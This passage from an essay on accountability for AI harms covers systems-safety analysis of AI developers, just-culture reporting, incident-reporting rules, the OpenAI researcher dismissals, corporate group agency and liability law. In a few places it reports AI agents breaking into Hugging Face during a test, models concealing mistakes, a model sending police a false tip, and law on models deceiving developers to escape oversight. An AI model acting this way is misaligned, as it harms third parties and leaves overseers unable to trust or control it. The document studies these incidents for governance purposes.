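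The most detailed findings about duties come from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They modelled a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They compiled one description of how such a company says it governs its models, from sources including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other reports from the companies, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act. They checked this description for gaps using STECA, a method related to STPA for systems still at the early concept stage. They also ran an STPA and used a third method for examining how ordinary variation in people's work can erode safeguards.

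Their model has 21 rows, each recording a controller, the action it takes, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. Where the public sources did not specify one of these, the researchers wrote "absent". They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The sources described technical monitoring and enforcement fairly fully but gave much less detail on who sets policy and who coordinates the controllers.

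Four of the 21 actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model if confidence in it falls far enough;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, within 24 hours.

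Nine of the model's fifteen controllers are AI systems or automated mechanisms. For four of the automated mechanisms, the sources describe the rules they enforce but not who writes and updates those rules, which was also the problem with the hospital's threshold.

Carlucci and colleagues also report an imbalance of authority. In the public sources, a senior safety officer can expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no counterpart is named with the power to contract it. However, the study's table also assigns the officer general decisions about scaling, including whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The imbalance is clearest once a model is in use, because no one is then named as responsible for pausing or restricting it. The table also marks feedback to the officer as absent for both kinds of decision. If that were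 true inside a company, the officer, like the hospital's management, would have the authority to decide but no specified way of learning whether the decision was right.

### Why a vacant post is a finding

If nobody has the job of pausing a model, a regulator has no responsible person to question about why it kept running. The regulator can still ask who had the authority to assign that job and why they didn't. A chief executive might find it hard to answer for every decision about a model, but should be able to say whose job it is to pause it.

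The best part of the system engineers' reply is that their method can find duties nobody was assigned. An inquiry that looks for misconduct can miss these, because nobody did anything wrong by failing to perform a task that nobody had. An analyst who goes through every command in turn has to record which controller is responsible for it. If there is none, the analyst can trace the gap to whoever higher up was supposed to organise the work.

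The empty spaces that Carlucci and colleagues found mean that an outsider can't tell whether a company has assigned someone to each of the four tasks. The researchers explicitly don't claim that the tasks are unassigned in practice, since a company may have appointed people without telling the public. They consider this lack of information most serious where the law already imposes the duty, as it does for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because outsiders ought to be able to verify compliance. The law gives those duties to the company, but the public documents don't show which person or team inside it performs them.

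Non-disclosure matters for accountability because a forum needs to know whom to question, but it is a much smaller failing than leaving the job undone. A company could correct it by publishing a job title, which would not make the model any safer. The finding is also about a generic developer, so no actual company has to respond to it. The researchers say the same procedure would work on a particular company if the analysts had access to its internal records. Such an analysis could establish whether the posts are vacant, and the company would then have to defend the answer. The researchers suggest giving the public aggregate figures for operational details that would be risky to publish, and giving the full data to a designated auditor under confidentiality.

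### A written duty and deserved blame

STPA identifies role responsibilities, which are not the same as culpability. An inquiry can use a full list of duties to decide whom to question, but not to predict their answers.

STPA before an accident can do more for accountability than CAST after one, even if the two diagrams are identical. Suppose the hospital and the vendor agree on the table before the tool goes into use, and the vendor then skips a test. The vendor has broken a duty it accepted. If an analyst writes the same table after the patient comes to harm, the vendor can fairly object that nobody had given it that duty. It may have had the duty anyway, under its contract or because any careful supplier would test its product, but the inquiry would have to show this separately.

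Leveson doesn't intend accident analysis to find culprits. In *Safety-III* she denies that accidents have a root cause, and writes that an investigation should identify why the control structure did not prevent the loss. The *STPA Handbook* has an example from the University of Graz, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip that a plane makes as it comes to a stop, and without this cue, pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to correct the software, though someone looking only at the components might have punished the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals.

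The pilots in this story did nothing wrong, so it is a good argument against blaming the nearest person too quickly. It is less helpful for judging a manager who knew about a fault and ignored it. Leveson's approach would still explain why the organisation let the manager ignore it, which might prevent the next accident, but someone else would have to decide what the manager deserves. Critics can reasonably say that defenders of system-level accounts are presenting a method for preventing accidents as a way to hold people accountable.

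A licensing body can borrow a safety engineer's control structure and ask different questions about it. But people who expect a disciplinary hearing may tell the engineer less, which is one reason some safety researchers want to withhold blame. The findings can also use the impersonal wording that Thompson criticised. The abstract of a May 2025 CAST study on sailors' welfare during ship overhauls, which MIT lists among its STAMP research, reports "systemic shortcomings in resourcing, planning and oversight". An abstract has little room for detail, so this is weak evidence about the study itself, but it shows how easily a summary can omit the duties the method is supposed to identify.

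### Who draws the structure and who can impose it

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise drawing its boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. This makes sense for engineering, since things like the weather can't carry out duties. But it also means the choice of boundary affects who has duties.

If the hospital commissions the analysis, it controls little beyond its own staff, so the model update counts as part of the environment. The duties then fall on the nurse, the IT team and management. If the vendor commissions it, the hospital's threshold and missing review may count as the environment instead, and the duties fall on the vendor's engineers. Either analysis could be competent and still leave out a party that the patient would like to question.

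The AI studies have boundaries of this kind. Mylius draws the boundary around the AI company, as do Carlucci and colleagues, while Barrett and colleagues concentrate on the people who operate a single system. These limits are reasonable for early work, but they mean that none of the three studies works out in detail what a regulator, a customer or a competing developer should do.

Even analysts who agree on the boundary may draw different diagrams inside it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. They call this normal for such methods, which they say make judgements open to audit but don't eliminate them. They also used language models to help read the sources and suggest scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

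A company under investigation could exploit this variation by hiring an analyst whose diagram gives it few duties. But a diagram is easier to challenge than a statement that "many factors contributed". If one analyst assigns the threshold check to the vendor and another assigns it to the hospital, a board can ask both parties for the document that shows whose duty it was. If neither can produce one, the analysts' disagreement reflects a real gap in the hospital's arrangements.

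Authority is a harder problem, because an analyst who proposes duties can't make anyone accept them. Inside the hospital, management can tell the IT team to check the threshold and nurses to report mismatches. It can bind the vendor only through their contract, and it has no contract with the AI company. Air traffic controllers can keep planes apart because airlines have to obey them. No one in the triage case has that kind of power over all five parties.

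The reply is therefore strongest within a single organisation, where someone at the top can assign every duty and answer for any left unassigned. It is weaker along a chain of companies, where the problem of many hands is often worst. Barrett and colleagues describe the same difficulty at a larger scale, where governments differ over how much risk is acceptable and competing AI developers may fail to agree on common safety standards. The table's proposal for the AI company is sensible, but the company has no obligation to keep the old model available for testing unless the vendor bargains for it or a legislature requires it.

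## The view that blame should be withheld so that people report

Controllers need feedback, and sometimes only the person who made a mistake knows about it. Suppose a nurse accepts a rating from the triage tool that is too low, notices the error ten minutes later and moves the patient up the queue. No one is harmed, and no one else sees the error. If the hospital disciplines nurses for such errors, this nurse has a good reason to keep quiet, and management goes on believing that the tool works.

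A just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes and keeps sanctions for reckless or intentional conduct. The British psychologist James Reason made the idea prominent in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). On this view, punishing a slip achieves little because nobody chooses to misread a number, and it discourages staff from reporting similar slips. Punishment is easier to justify when someone knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, because a penalty may deter that choice. Reason therefore rejected a general amnesty, which he thought most staff would find unfair.

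### Errors, risky habits and recklessness

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, adapted the idea for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). Many hospitals now use a version of his scheme that separates human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness.

A human error is unintended, as when a nurse misreads a score. The manager should console the nurse and look at how the screen displays scores. At-risk behaviour is a habit whose danger people no longer notice or think is justified, as when nurses on a busy ward stop looking at the patient once the tool has given a rating. Marx recommends coaching them and removing whatever rewards the shortcut. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A technician is reckless, and may deserve punishment, if he knows that the alert threshold is blocking warnings about very sick patients but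 leaves it unchanged to avoid complaints about alarms.

Marx also objects to letting the outcome decide the penalty. If two nurses misread the same score and only one patient is harmed, both made the same mistake. A hospital that punishes only the unlucky nurse teaches its staff little about safe conduct.

Reason borrowed a substitution test from Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors, to help managers decide where a case falls. The manager asks whether someone with similar training and experience, knowing only what the person knew at the time, would probably have done the same. If so, blame is inappropriate. The hurried nurse in the original triage case easily passes this test, since most nurses with minutes to decide and no second reader would have accepted the rating.

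The test compares people with their peers, so it also excuses a bad habit that everyone shares. That is acceptable for the nurses, because a habit shared by a whole ward usually has a cause outside any one nurse, such as the staffing level. An inquiry can then question management, which set that level.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, doubts that such tests can settle the matter. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argues that people spend too much effort on where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct and too little on who draws it. On his view, "reckless" is a judgement somebody makes afterwards, usually knowing the outcome, and not a property an investigator finds in the act. If the manager who ended the second review also decides whether the nurse was reckless, the person judging the case has a stake in it. Dekker wants organisations to settle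 in advance who will decide, and to involve people who know the work.

Dekker's question improves on the tests but can't replace them. An impartial panel still needs some idea of what recklessness is, or staff won't be able to predict its decisions.

### How aviation separates learning from sanction

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

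The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promises not to fine a reporter or suspend the reporter's licence for a violation, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
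- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days.

The FAA waives only the penalty and may still record that a violation took place. It waives nothing if there was an accident. The immunity is therefore mainly a way to get information about near misses.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation after an accident and excludes apportioning blame or liability. It also calls for states to keep judicial proceedings separate from the investigation, and restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes. A national authority can still release protected records if it decides that the benefit outweighs the damage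 to future investigations.

United States federal law goes further for reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which no one may use as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident. Under the Board's regulations, this ban covers the Board's own report, which includes its finding of probable cause, but litigants may use its investigators' factual reports. A bereaved family can't show a jury the Board's conclusion that a faulty repair caused the crash, but it can use the facts about the repair and call its own expert.

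None of these rules releases an airline or a manufacturer from liability. The reporting system protects individual reporters from certain penalties, and Annex 13 and the NTSB rule protect the inquiry. For deaths on international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline pay proven damages up to a set limit even if it was not at fault, and beyond that limit unless it shows it was not negligent. So aviation, which people cite as a "no-blame" industry, is only partly one.

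Protecting people from punishment does seem to produce reports. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let aviation staff report confidentially and without punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, records that reports in Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so the rise reflects the combined effect of immunity and compulsion and may be weak evidence for the effect of immunity alone.

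### The argument in medicine

Hospitals adopted the no-blame approach around 2000, and two prominent supporters of the patient-safety movement later argued that it had gone too far. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost accepted that most errors are honest and that hospitals should treat them as system failures. But they argued that a doctor who repeatedly ignores a simple rule is, at some point, making a choice. Their example was hand washing, which doctors and nurses knew prevented infections. Many hospitals still had low compliance after years of campaigns.

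They proposed that doctors who kept breaking such rules after a warning should lose the right to treat patients for a week or two. But several conditions had to be met first, which put the organisation's duties before the individual's. The practice had to matter and have good evidence behind it, staff had to know about it, and the hospital had to make it easy to follow and audit compliance fairly. A hospital with no sinks near the beds, for example, could not suspend anyone for not washing their hands.

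Wachter and Pronovost also warned that if doctors invoked "no blame" reflexively, regulators and legislators would see a profession protecting its own members. Critics of system-level accounts of AI harm have a similar suspicion.

Evidence on whether just-culture programmes work in hospitals is thin. Marc Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals*, found that most of the hospitals he surveyed had adopted such a programme, but saw little sign that their staff had become less afraid of punishment. Adopting a policy evidently doesn't guarantee that staff will believe in it, and a nurse who has seen a colleague lose her job will probably give it less weight. Kaur and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, reported better results at Mersey Care, an English health trust where incident reports rose and suspensions and dismissals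 fell after it adopted Dekker's approach. However, Dekker co-wrote the paper, and a before-and-after comparison of one trust can't rule out other explanations.

### Reporting by AI developers

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a scheme for reporting misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published its first six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days, or twelve if the case needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track, and security or legal obligations may delay the details further. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can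 appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI set these deadlines itself. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI can therefore change the deadlines or miss them without breaking any rule. The shortest deadlines also cover the cases that matter least to outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI said this incident would have gone on the slower track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The earliest of the six cases it did publish dated from the previous October, and six business days is a small part of the eleven months that case took to be published.

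A month later, on 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued their own guidance, a set of ten voluntary practices for developers who train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, write a report after each incident, verify containment before restarting, and notify any party whose systems the agent compromised. They also invite developers to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, after meeting any legal duty to report.

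Including near misses follows aviation's example, but in a cockpit the person who made the mistake usually knows about it first, so a promise of leniency can persuade them to report it. When an AI agent crosses a boundary, there may be no human who knows. Nobody can offer the agent immunity in return for a report, and in some of OpenAI's six cases the models had concealed mistakes. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security vendor, describes an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July, which Anthropic did not detect for 72 days. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay, but a just culture could not have, because nobody was withholding a report for fear of blame.

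Leniency can still help with the human errors in such incidents. The name mix-up by Irregular's engineers was the kind of mistake that a just culture is meant to encourage people to report. An engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet may also be the first to realise it, and reporting it a few hours sooner could matter.

Reports also create legal risk for the company. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The federal practices don't address legal privilege. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to have counsel direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve privilege. That is sound advice for a client, but if every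 company follows it, fewer findings will reach other developers.

### What the law requires

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, examines compulsory incident reporting rules in its September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The wording of the state's law, SB 53, helps to explain this. A developer must report loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), if either causes death or bodily injury. It must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape oversight, but only if the deception shows a materially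 greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. An intrusion that exposes another company's data but injures nobody can fall outside all of these requirements.

OpenAI notified the European authorities. But GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. It recommends that legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that they require independent investigation of serious cases and specify what data developers must preserve. To encourage early and candid reports, it proposes pilot "safe harbor" arrangements. It also proposes checks that developers carry out their planned repairs.

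The California threshold would be strange in aviation, where the most valuable reports concern flights on which nobody was hurt. The threshold is easier to defend if reports are mainly meant to start enforcement, since a state may not want to investigate a company over every odd output. Under GovAI's proposals, regulators would have to both learn from reports and enforce rules, and a low threshold will work better if developers know which reports could lead to a penalty.

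### The dismissals at OpenAI

About two weeks after announcing its reporting scheme, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The two sides give incompatible accounts of why.

Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports OpenAI's first statement, issued on 1 October. The company said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October, it added that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces this later statement, in which OpenAI denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns. The company promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes"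 and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. In posts reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had communicated or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers said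 in a letter to the company's safety bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Both sides agree that the dispute concerns information, and at least two of the researchers connect it with outside safety organisations, so the central question may be what OpenAI had authorised them to share. The substitution test is whether another researcher with Korbak's job would have told METR the same things. Outsiders cannot apply it without knowing what he told METR.

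OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) forbids retaliation and lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company. But it defines these authorities as public bodies such as regulators, the police and Congress, which excludes private evaluators such as METR, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. SB 53 has a similar limit, protecting certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. A researcher who takes a concern to an independent evaluator could therefore fall outside both protections, even if the evaluator is best able to understand it.

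Strictly, a just culture protects people who report their own mistakes, whereas the three researchers say they were criticising their employer. But both protections depend on the same trust, and Dekker's question applies to both. OpenAI wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the alleged breach, decided it was not a good-faith mistake and kept the findings private. An employer has fair reasons for privacy, which protects the people dismissed as well as the company, and details of the breach might reveal the sensitive information. But OpenAI's remaining researchers can't tell from its statements what they must avoid, and some may avoid talking to outside evaluators at all. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion, which would give staff a reason to believe OpenAI if its account is true.

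### Whether a company can claim the same protection

The case for protecting the triage nurse from blame is that the nurse did not choose the staffing level, the threshold or the tool, and is easy to punish. A company that develops AI, by contrast, decides how to isolate its test machines, how many people watch them and how much time they have. It also decides whom to hire, and a company that admires aviation's attitude to blame could recruit some of aviation's safety staff. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, wrote in an essay quoted at length by the AI newsletter thezvi that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

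The substitution test works poorly for companies. If every leading developer tests dangerous agents on a tight schedule, a replacement company would probably have done the same, and the test would excuse them all. With the nurses, an inquiry could move up to the managers who had set the conditions. A company's leaders usually have no superior, although competitors and investors put pressure on them. American courts long ago rejected the defence that the rest of the industry did the same. In the *T. J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

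The best argument for giving companies some protection is that outsiders can't demand records of an incident they have never heard of. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. A developer that expects a large fine for every disclosure may put less effort into looking for incidents, and so have less to disclose.

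Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline that reports its own violation can avoid a civil penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the airline stopped the conduct at once, and it reported the violation promptly and before the FAA found out. The airline must also fix the problem comprehensively, to the FAA's satisfaction, whereas an individual pilot only has to send a report. Passengers can still sue the airline.

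An AI developer could reasonably ask for the same bargain, and GovAI's safe harbour, combined with its checks on repairs, comes close to it. The bargain would not justify keeping the facts from people whose systems the developer's agents had entered, or exempting the developer from paying for the damage. It also would not automatically protect employees, since a company could dismiss the engineer who reported an incident even if the regulator forgave the company for it. The regulator could prevent this by withdrawing leniency from any developer that punishes the person who reported the incident.

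## The view that the organisation itself should answer

A nurse or a test engineer may have a good excuse for an error when the employer has none. Some philosophers argue that the employer itself can deserve blame, because a hospital or an AI company may be a group agent, meaning an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them through its own procedures. If they are right, investigators who find that every employee involved had a good excuse would still need to consider whether the hospital is to blame.

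Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) begins with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that a "disease of sloppiness" ran through the whole company, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but English law then required them to show that a senior individual was personally guilty of the crime. The judge stopped the trial in 1990 because the evidence did not show this. A company was therefore less likely to be convicted if its carelessness was widespread than if one director was to blame. Parliament changed the rule in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets a jury consider how senior management as a whole organised the company's activities.

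### How a company can have its own reasons

The American philosopher Peter French gave the classic argument for corporate blame in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He held that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for what counts as a company decision. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises his claim that this structure turns the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision.

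Suppose three executives vote to release an AI model. One wants a bonus, another wants to please the chief executive, and the third is tired of arguing. The company's stated policy is to win hospital customers. If the executives followed the voting rules and the release fits that policy, French would say that the company's own reason for releasing the model was to win hospital customers, even though none of the three voted for that reason.

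Pettit and Christian List developed a fuller theory in their book *Group Agency* (2011). In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. He accepts that even a thermostat qualifies. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on those judgements, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and have control over what it does. A crowd that causes a stampede meets none of these three conditions, but a company with a board, a compliance department and a research staff can meet them all.

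List argues that group agents are real, and not a figure of speech, because social scientists need them in their explanations. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its goals and its beliefs about the market, and he thinks we may provisionally accept as real whatever our best explanations require. This supports treating companies as units more than it supports blaming them. An economist can predict a firm's prices by supposing that it wants profit, just as an engineer can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. The case for blame depends more on whether a company can decide something that its members did not.

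### A launch that two of three members opposed

Suppose an AI company has a three-member launch panel. Its rule is to release a model if and only if the safety tests and the containment (the barriers that keep the model out of systems it shouldn't reach) are both adequate.

| | Tests adequate? | Containment adequate? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
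| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two premises and applies its rule, it launches the model, although two of its three members oppose this. If it votes directly on the launch, it decides against it. The panel can't adopt all three majority views, because its minutes would then record that both conditions for a launch were met and that the model must not be launched. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

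Voting on the premises is defensible because it gives the company a set of reasons to show a regulator. Something similar happens whenever one team signs off the tests, another signs off the containment, and nobody votes on the launch.

List's own example is a court of three judges with three premises. The same thing happens to the panel if its rule gains a third condition, that monitoring is adequate, and each member rejects a different one of the three. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the panel launches a model that none of its members would have launched. If people are responsible only for decisions they supported, nobody on the panel is responsible for this one. List adds that, in general, a group that votes on several logically connected issues can't follow the majority on every one of them without sometimes contradicting itself. The group's view therefore can't always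 be the view of most of its members, and its responsibility can't always be divided among them.

The example doesn't fully excuse the members. Suppose the panel in the table launches the model and the containment fails. A and C both judged the containment adequate, and an inquiry can ask them why. B voted that the tests were adequate, and without that vote the panel would have refused. So all three contributed, and A or C may have been careless. But if A and C judged reasonably on the evidence they had, only the procedure is left to criticise, because it allowed a launch that two of the three members opposed. The company and whoever chose the procedure are answerable for it.

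A company could avoid the problem by letting one executive decide. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about settings like this one. If a procedure always makes at least one individual responsible for the outcome, and never fragments responsibility (roughly, by making different people responsible for different features of the outcome), it must be a dictatorship. The company would know whom to question, but would lose the protection of having three people look for problems.

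### What the hospital could have prevented

Group agency gives a clearer answer to the problem of many hands in the version of the triage case with five safeguards, where all five lapse and any three lapses are enough for harm. Three of the safeguards were the responsibility of the hospital, through its IT team, management and nurse. If the hospital had kept those three working, only two would have lapsed and the patient would have been safe. The hospital could therefore have prevented the harm, although neither the IT team, management nor the nurse could have done so alone.

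Holding the organisation itself responsible works only if the parties grouped together control enough of the outcome. The AI company and the vendor have two safeguards between them, so if they merged, the new company could still truthfully say that three lapses would have remained even if it had complied. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) makes the same point with factories whose pollution can kill the fish in nearby lakes. Putting several factories under one company can produce an agent that could always have saved the fish, but in one of the paper's examples, merging two of the three factories still leaves a gap in responsibility. The argument also assumes that someone at the hospital, such as its board, had the power to coordinate all three safeguards.

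Thompson objected that blaming an organisation leaves its members all equally guilty or all excused. List's version avoids this by holding that individuals may also answer for a group's act if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. In the hospital, that could mean the manager who ended the second review, the board that approved the budget, and whoever set up the tool without giving anyone the job of checking its threshold. List expects that their combined responsibility will sometimes be less than the hospital's.

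### Objections to blaming a company

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that a company cannot be blamed because it has no mind. On his view, we only speak as if a company had intentions. The people who carry out its acts have real intentions and control their own movements, so they bear the moral responsibility.

List agrees that companies have no conscious experience, and he denies them any rights beyond those that serve people's interests. But he holds that blame requires the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, which a company can have through its procedures. Velasquez seems right that a company can't feel remorse, and anyone who thinks blame is pointless without remorse will side with him. But much of the practical case for making companies answer doesn't depend on remorse. A company can send someone to explain its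 conduct to a forum and can bear the consequences, which is all that accountability in Bovens's sense requires. It can also owe compensation whether or not it has a mind.

Another objection is that the punishment falls on the wrong people. A fine lowers the value of the company's shares, and the shareholders had no vote on the launch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that Joel Feinberg used the term "vicarious punishment" for cases where a whole group suffers for the wrongs of a few, which conflicts with the ideal that people answer for their own faults.

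This objection is weak when applied to compensation. If the company doesn't pay, the victim bears the loss, despite having no share of the profits and even less say in the decision than the shareholders. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. The objection is stronger against fines that go beyond compensation, especially for a public hospital, where the money would come out of patient care. But courts and regulators have other penalties, such as restrictions on an organisation's permission to operate, which List mentions. Ordering the hospital to suspend the tool until it restores the second review would harm patients less than a large fine and would deal with the cause.

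The last objection is that blaming the company protects the people who made the decisions, as victims' families complained about the prosecution of Boeing. A company can pay, apologise and keep the same executives in the same jobs. The 2007 Act partly supports this objection, since no individual can be guilty of aiding the corporate offence, although prosecutors can still charge a person with ordinary manslaughter. List's account permits blaming both the company and its executives, but a prosecutor with a limited budget may charge only the company. The remedy is to give executives duties of their own.

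### Whether an AI system could answer instead

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extends the theory to machines. List argues that companies and autonomous AI systems are both non-human agents, and that the same three conditions should decide whether either is fit to be held responsible. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet them, but wrote that existing systems at the time did not. Models have since become fluent in arguing about right and wrong, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea that they meet the first condition. But a model owns nothing that a court could take, so for now someone else has to pay any damages.

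List thinks people may not always be able to bear all the responsibility that an AI harm seems to call for. He suggests that a designer may be like the parent of an adult, who helped to make the agent but doesn't answer for everything it does. He therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible, or if its legal representatives have taken on full responsibility for it, backed by assets or insurance. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators. He wants to stop people from escaping liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

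*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a transfer of liability fills a gap only if there was already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. That may be true within one company, where the transfer would only record a responsibility the company already had. But a transfer would still be useful in a chain of companies. If the hospital could not switch on the triage tool until the AI company, the vendor or the hospital had signed to accept liability for it, they would have to settle beforehand which of them answers for the ratings.

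### Employers, careless companies and keepers of wild animals

Lawyers can make a company pay without relying on a theory of group minds. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers which legal claims Hugging Face could bring after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. If an OpenAI employee had done it, Weil writes, the company would be vicariously liable, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. But American law doesn't treat an AI system as an employee or as a person with legal duties, so there is no wrongdoer whose conduct OpenAI must answer for.

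Changing that rule would help only in some cases. Weil explains that a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were like the first bouncer because they were pursuing the test score they had been set. A model pursuing a goal of its own would resemble the second, so vicarious liability might fail in the cases that worry safety researchers most.

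Weil thinks negligence would be difficult to prove, because a plaintiff would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in testing a frontier model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had relaxed its models' safeguards, but Weil is not convinced that this was unreasonable.

Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which people who use explosives or keep wild animals pay for the harm these cause, however careful they were. The rule exists for activities that remain dangerous even with reasonable precautions, and he argues that frontier AI development is one of them. He cites bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent.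 For harms too large for a developer to pay for, he would require liability insurance, starting when a company uses a model internally. He would also have courts consider punitive damages for risks that no insurer can cover.

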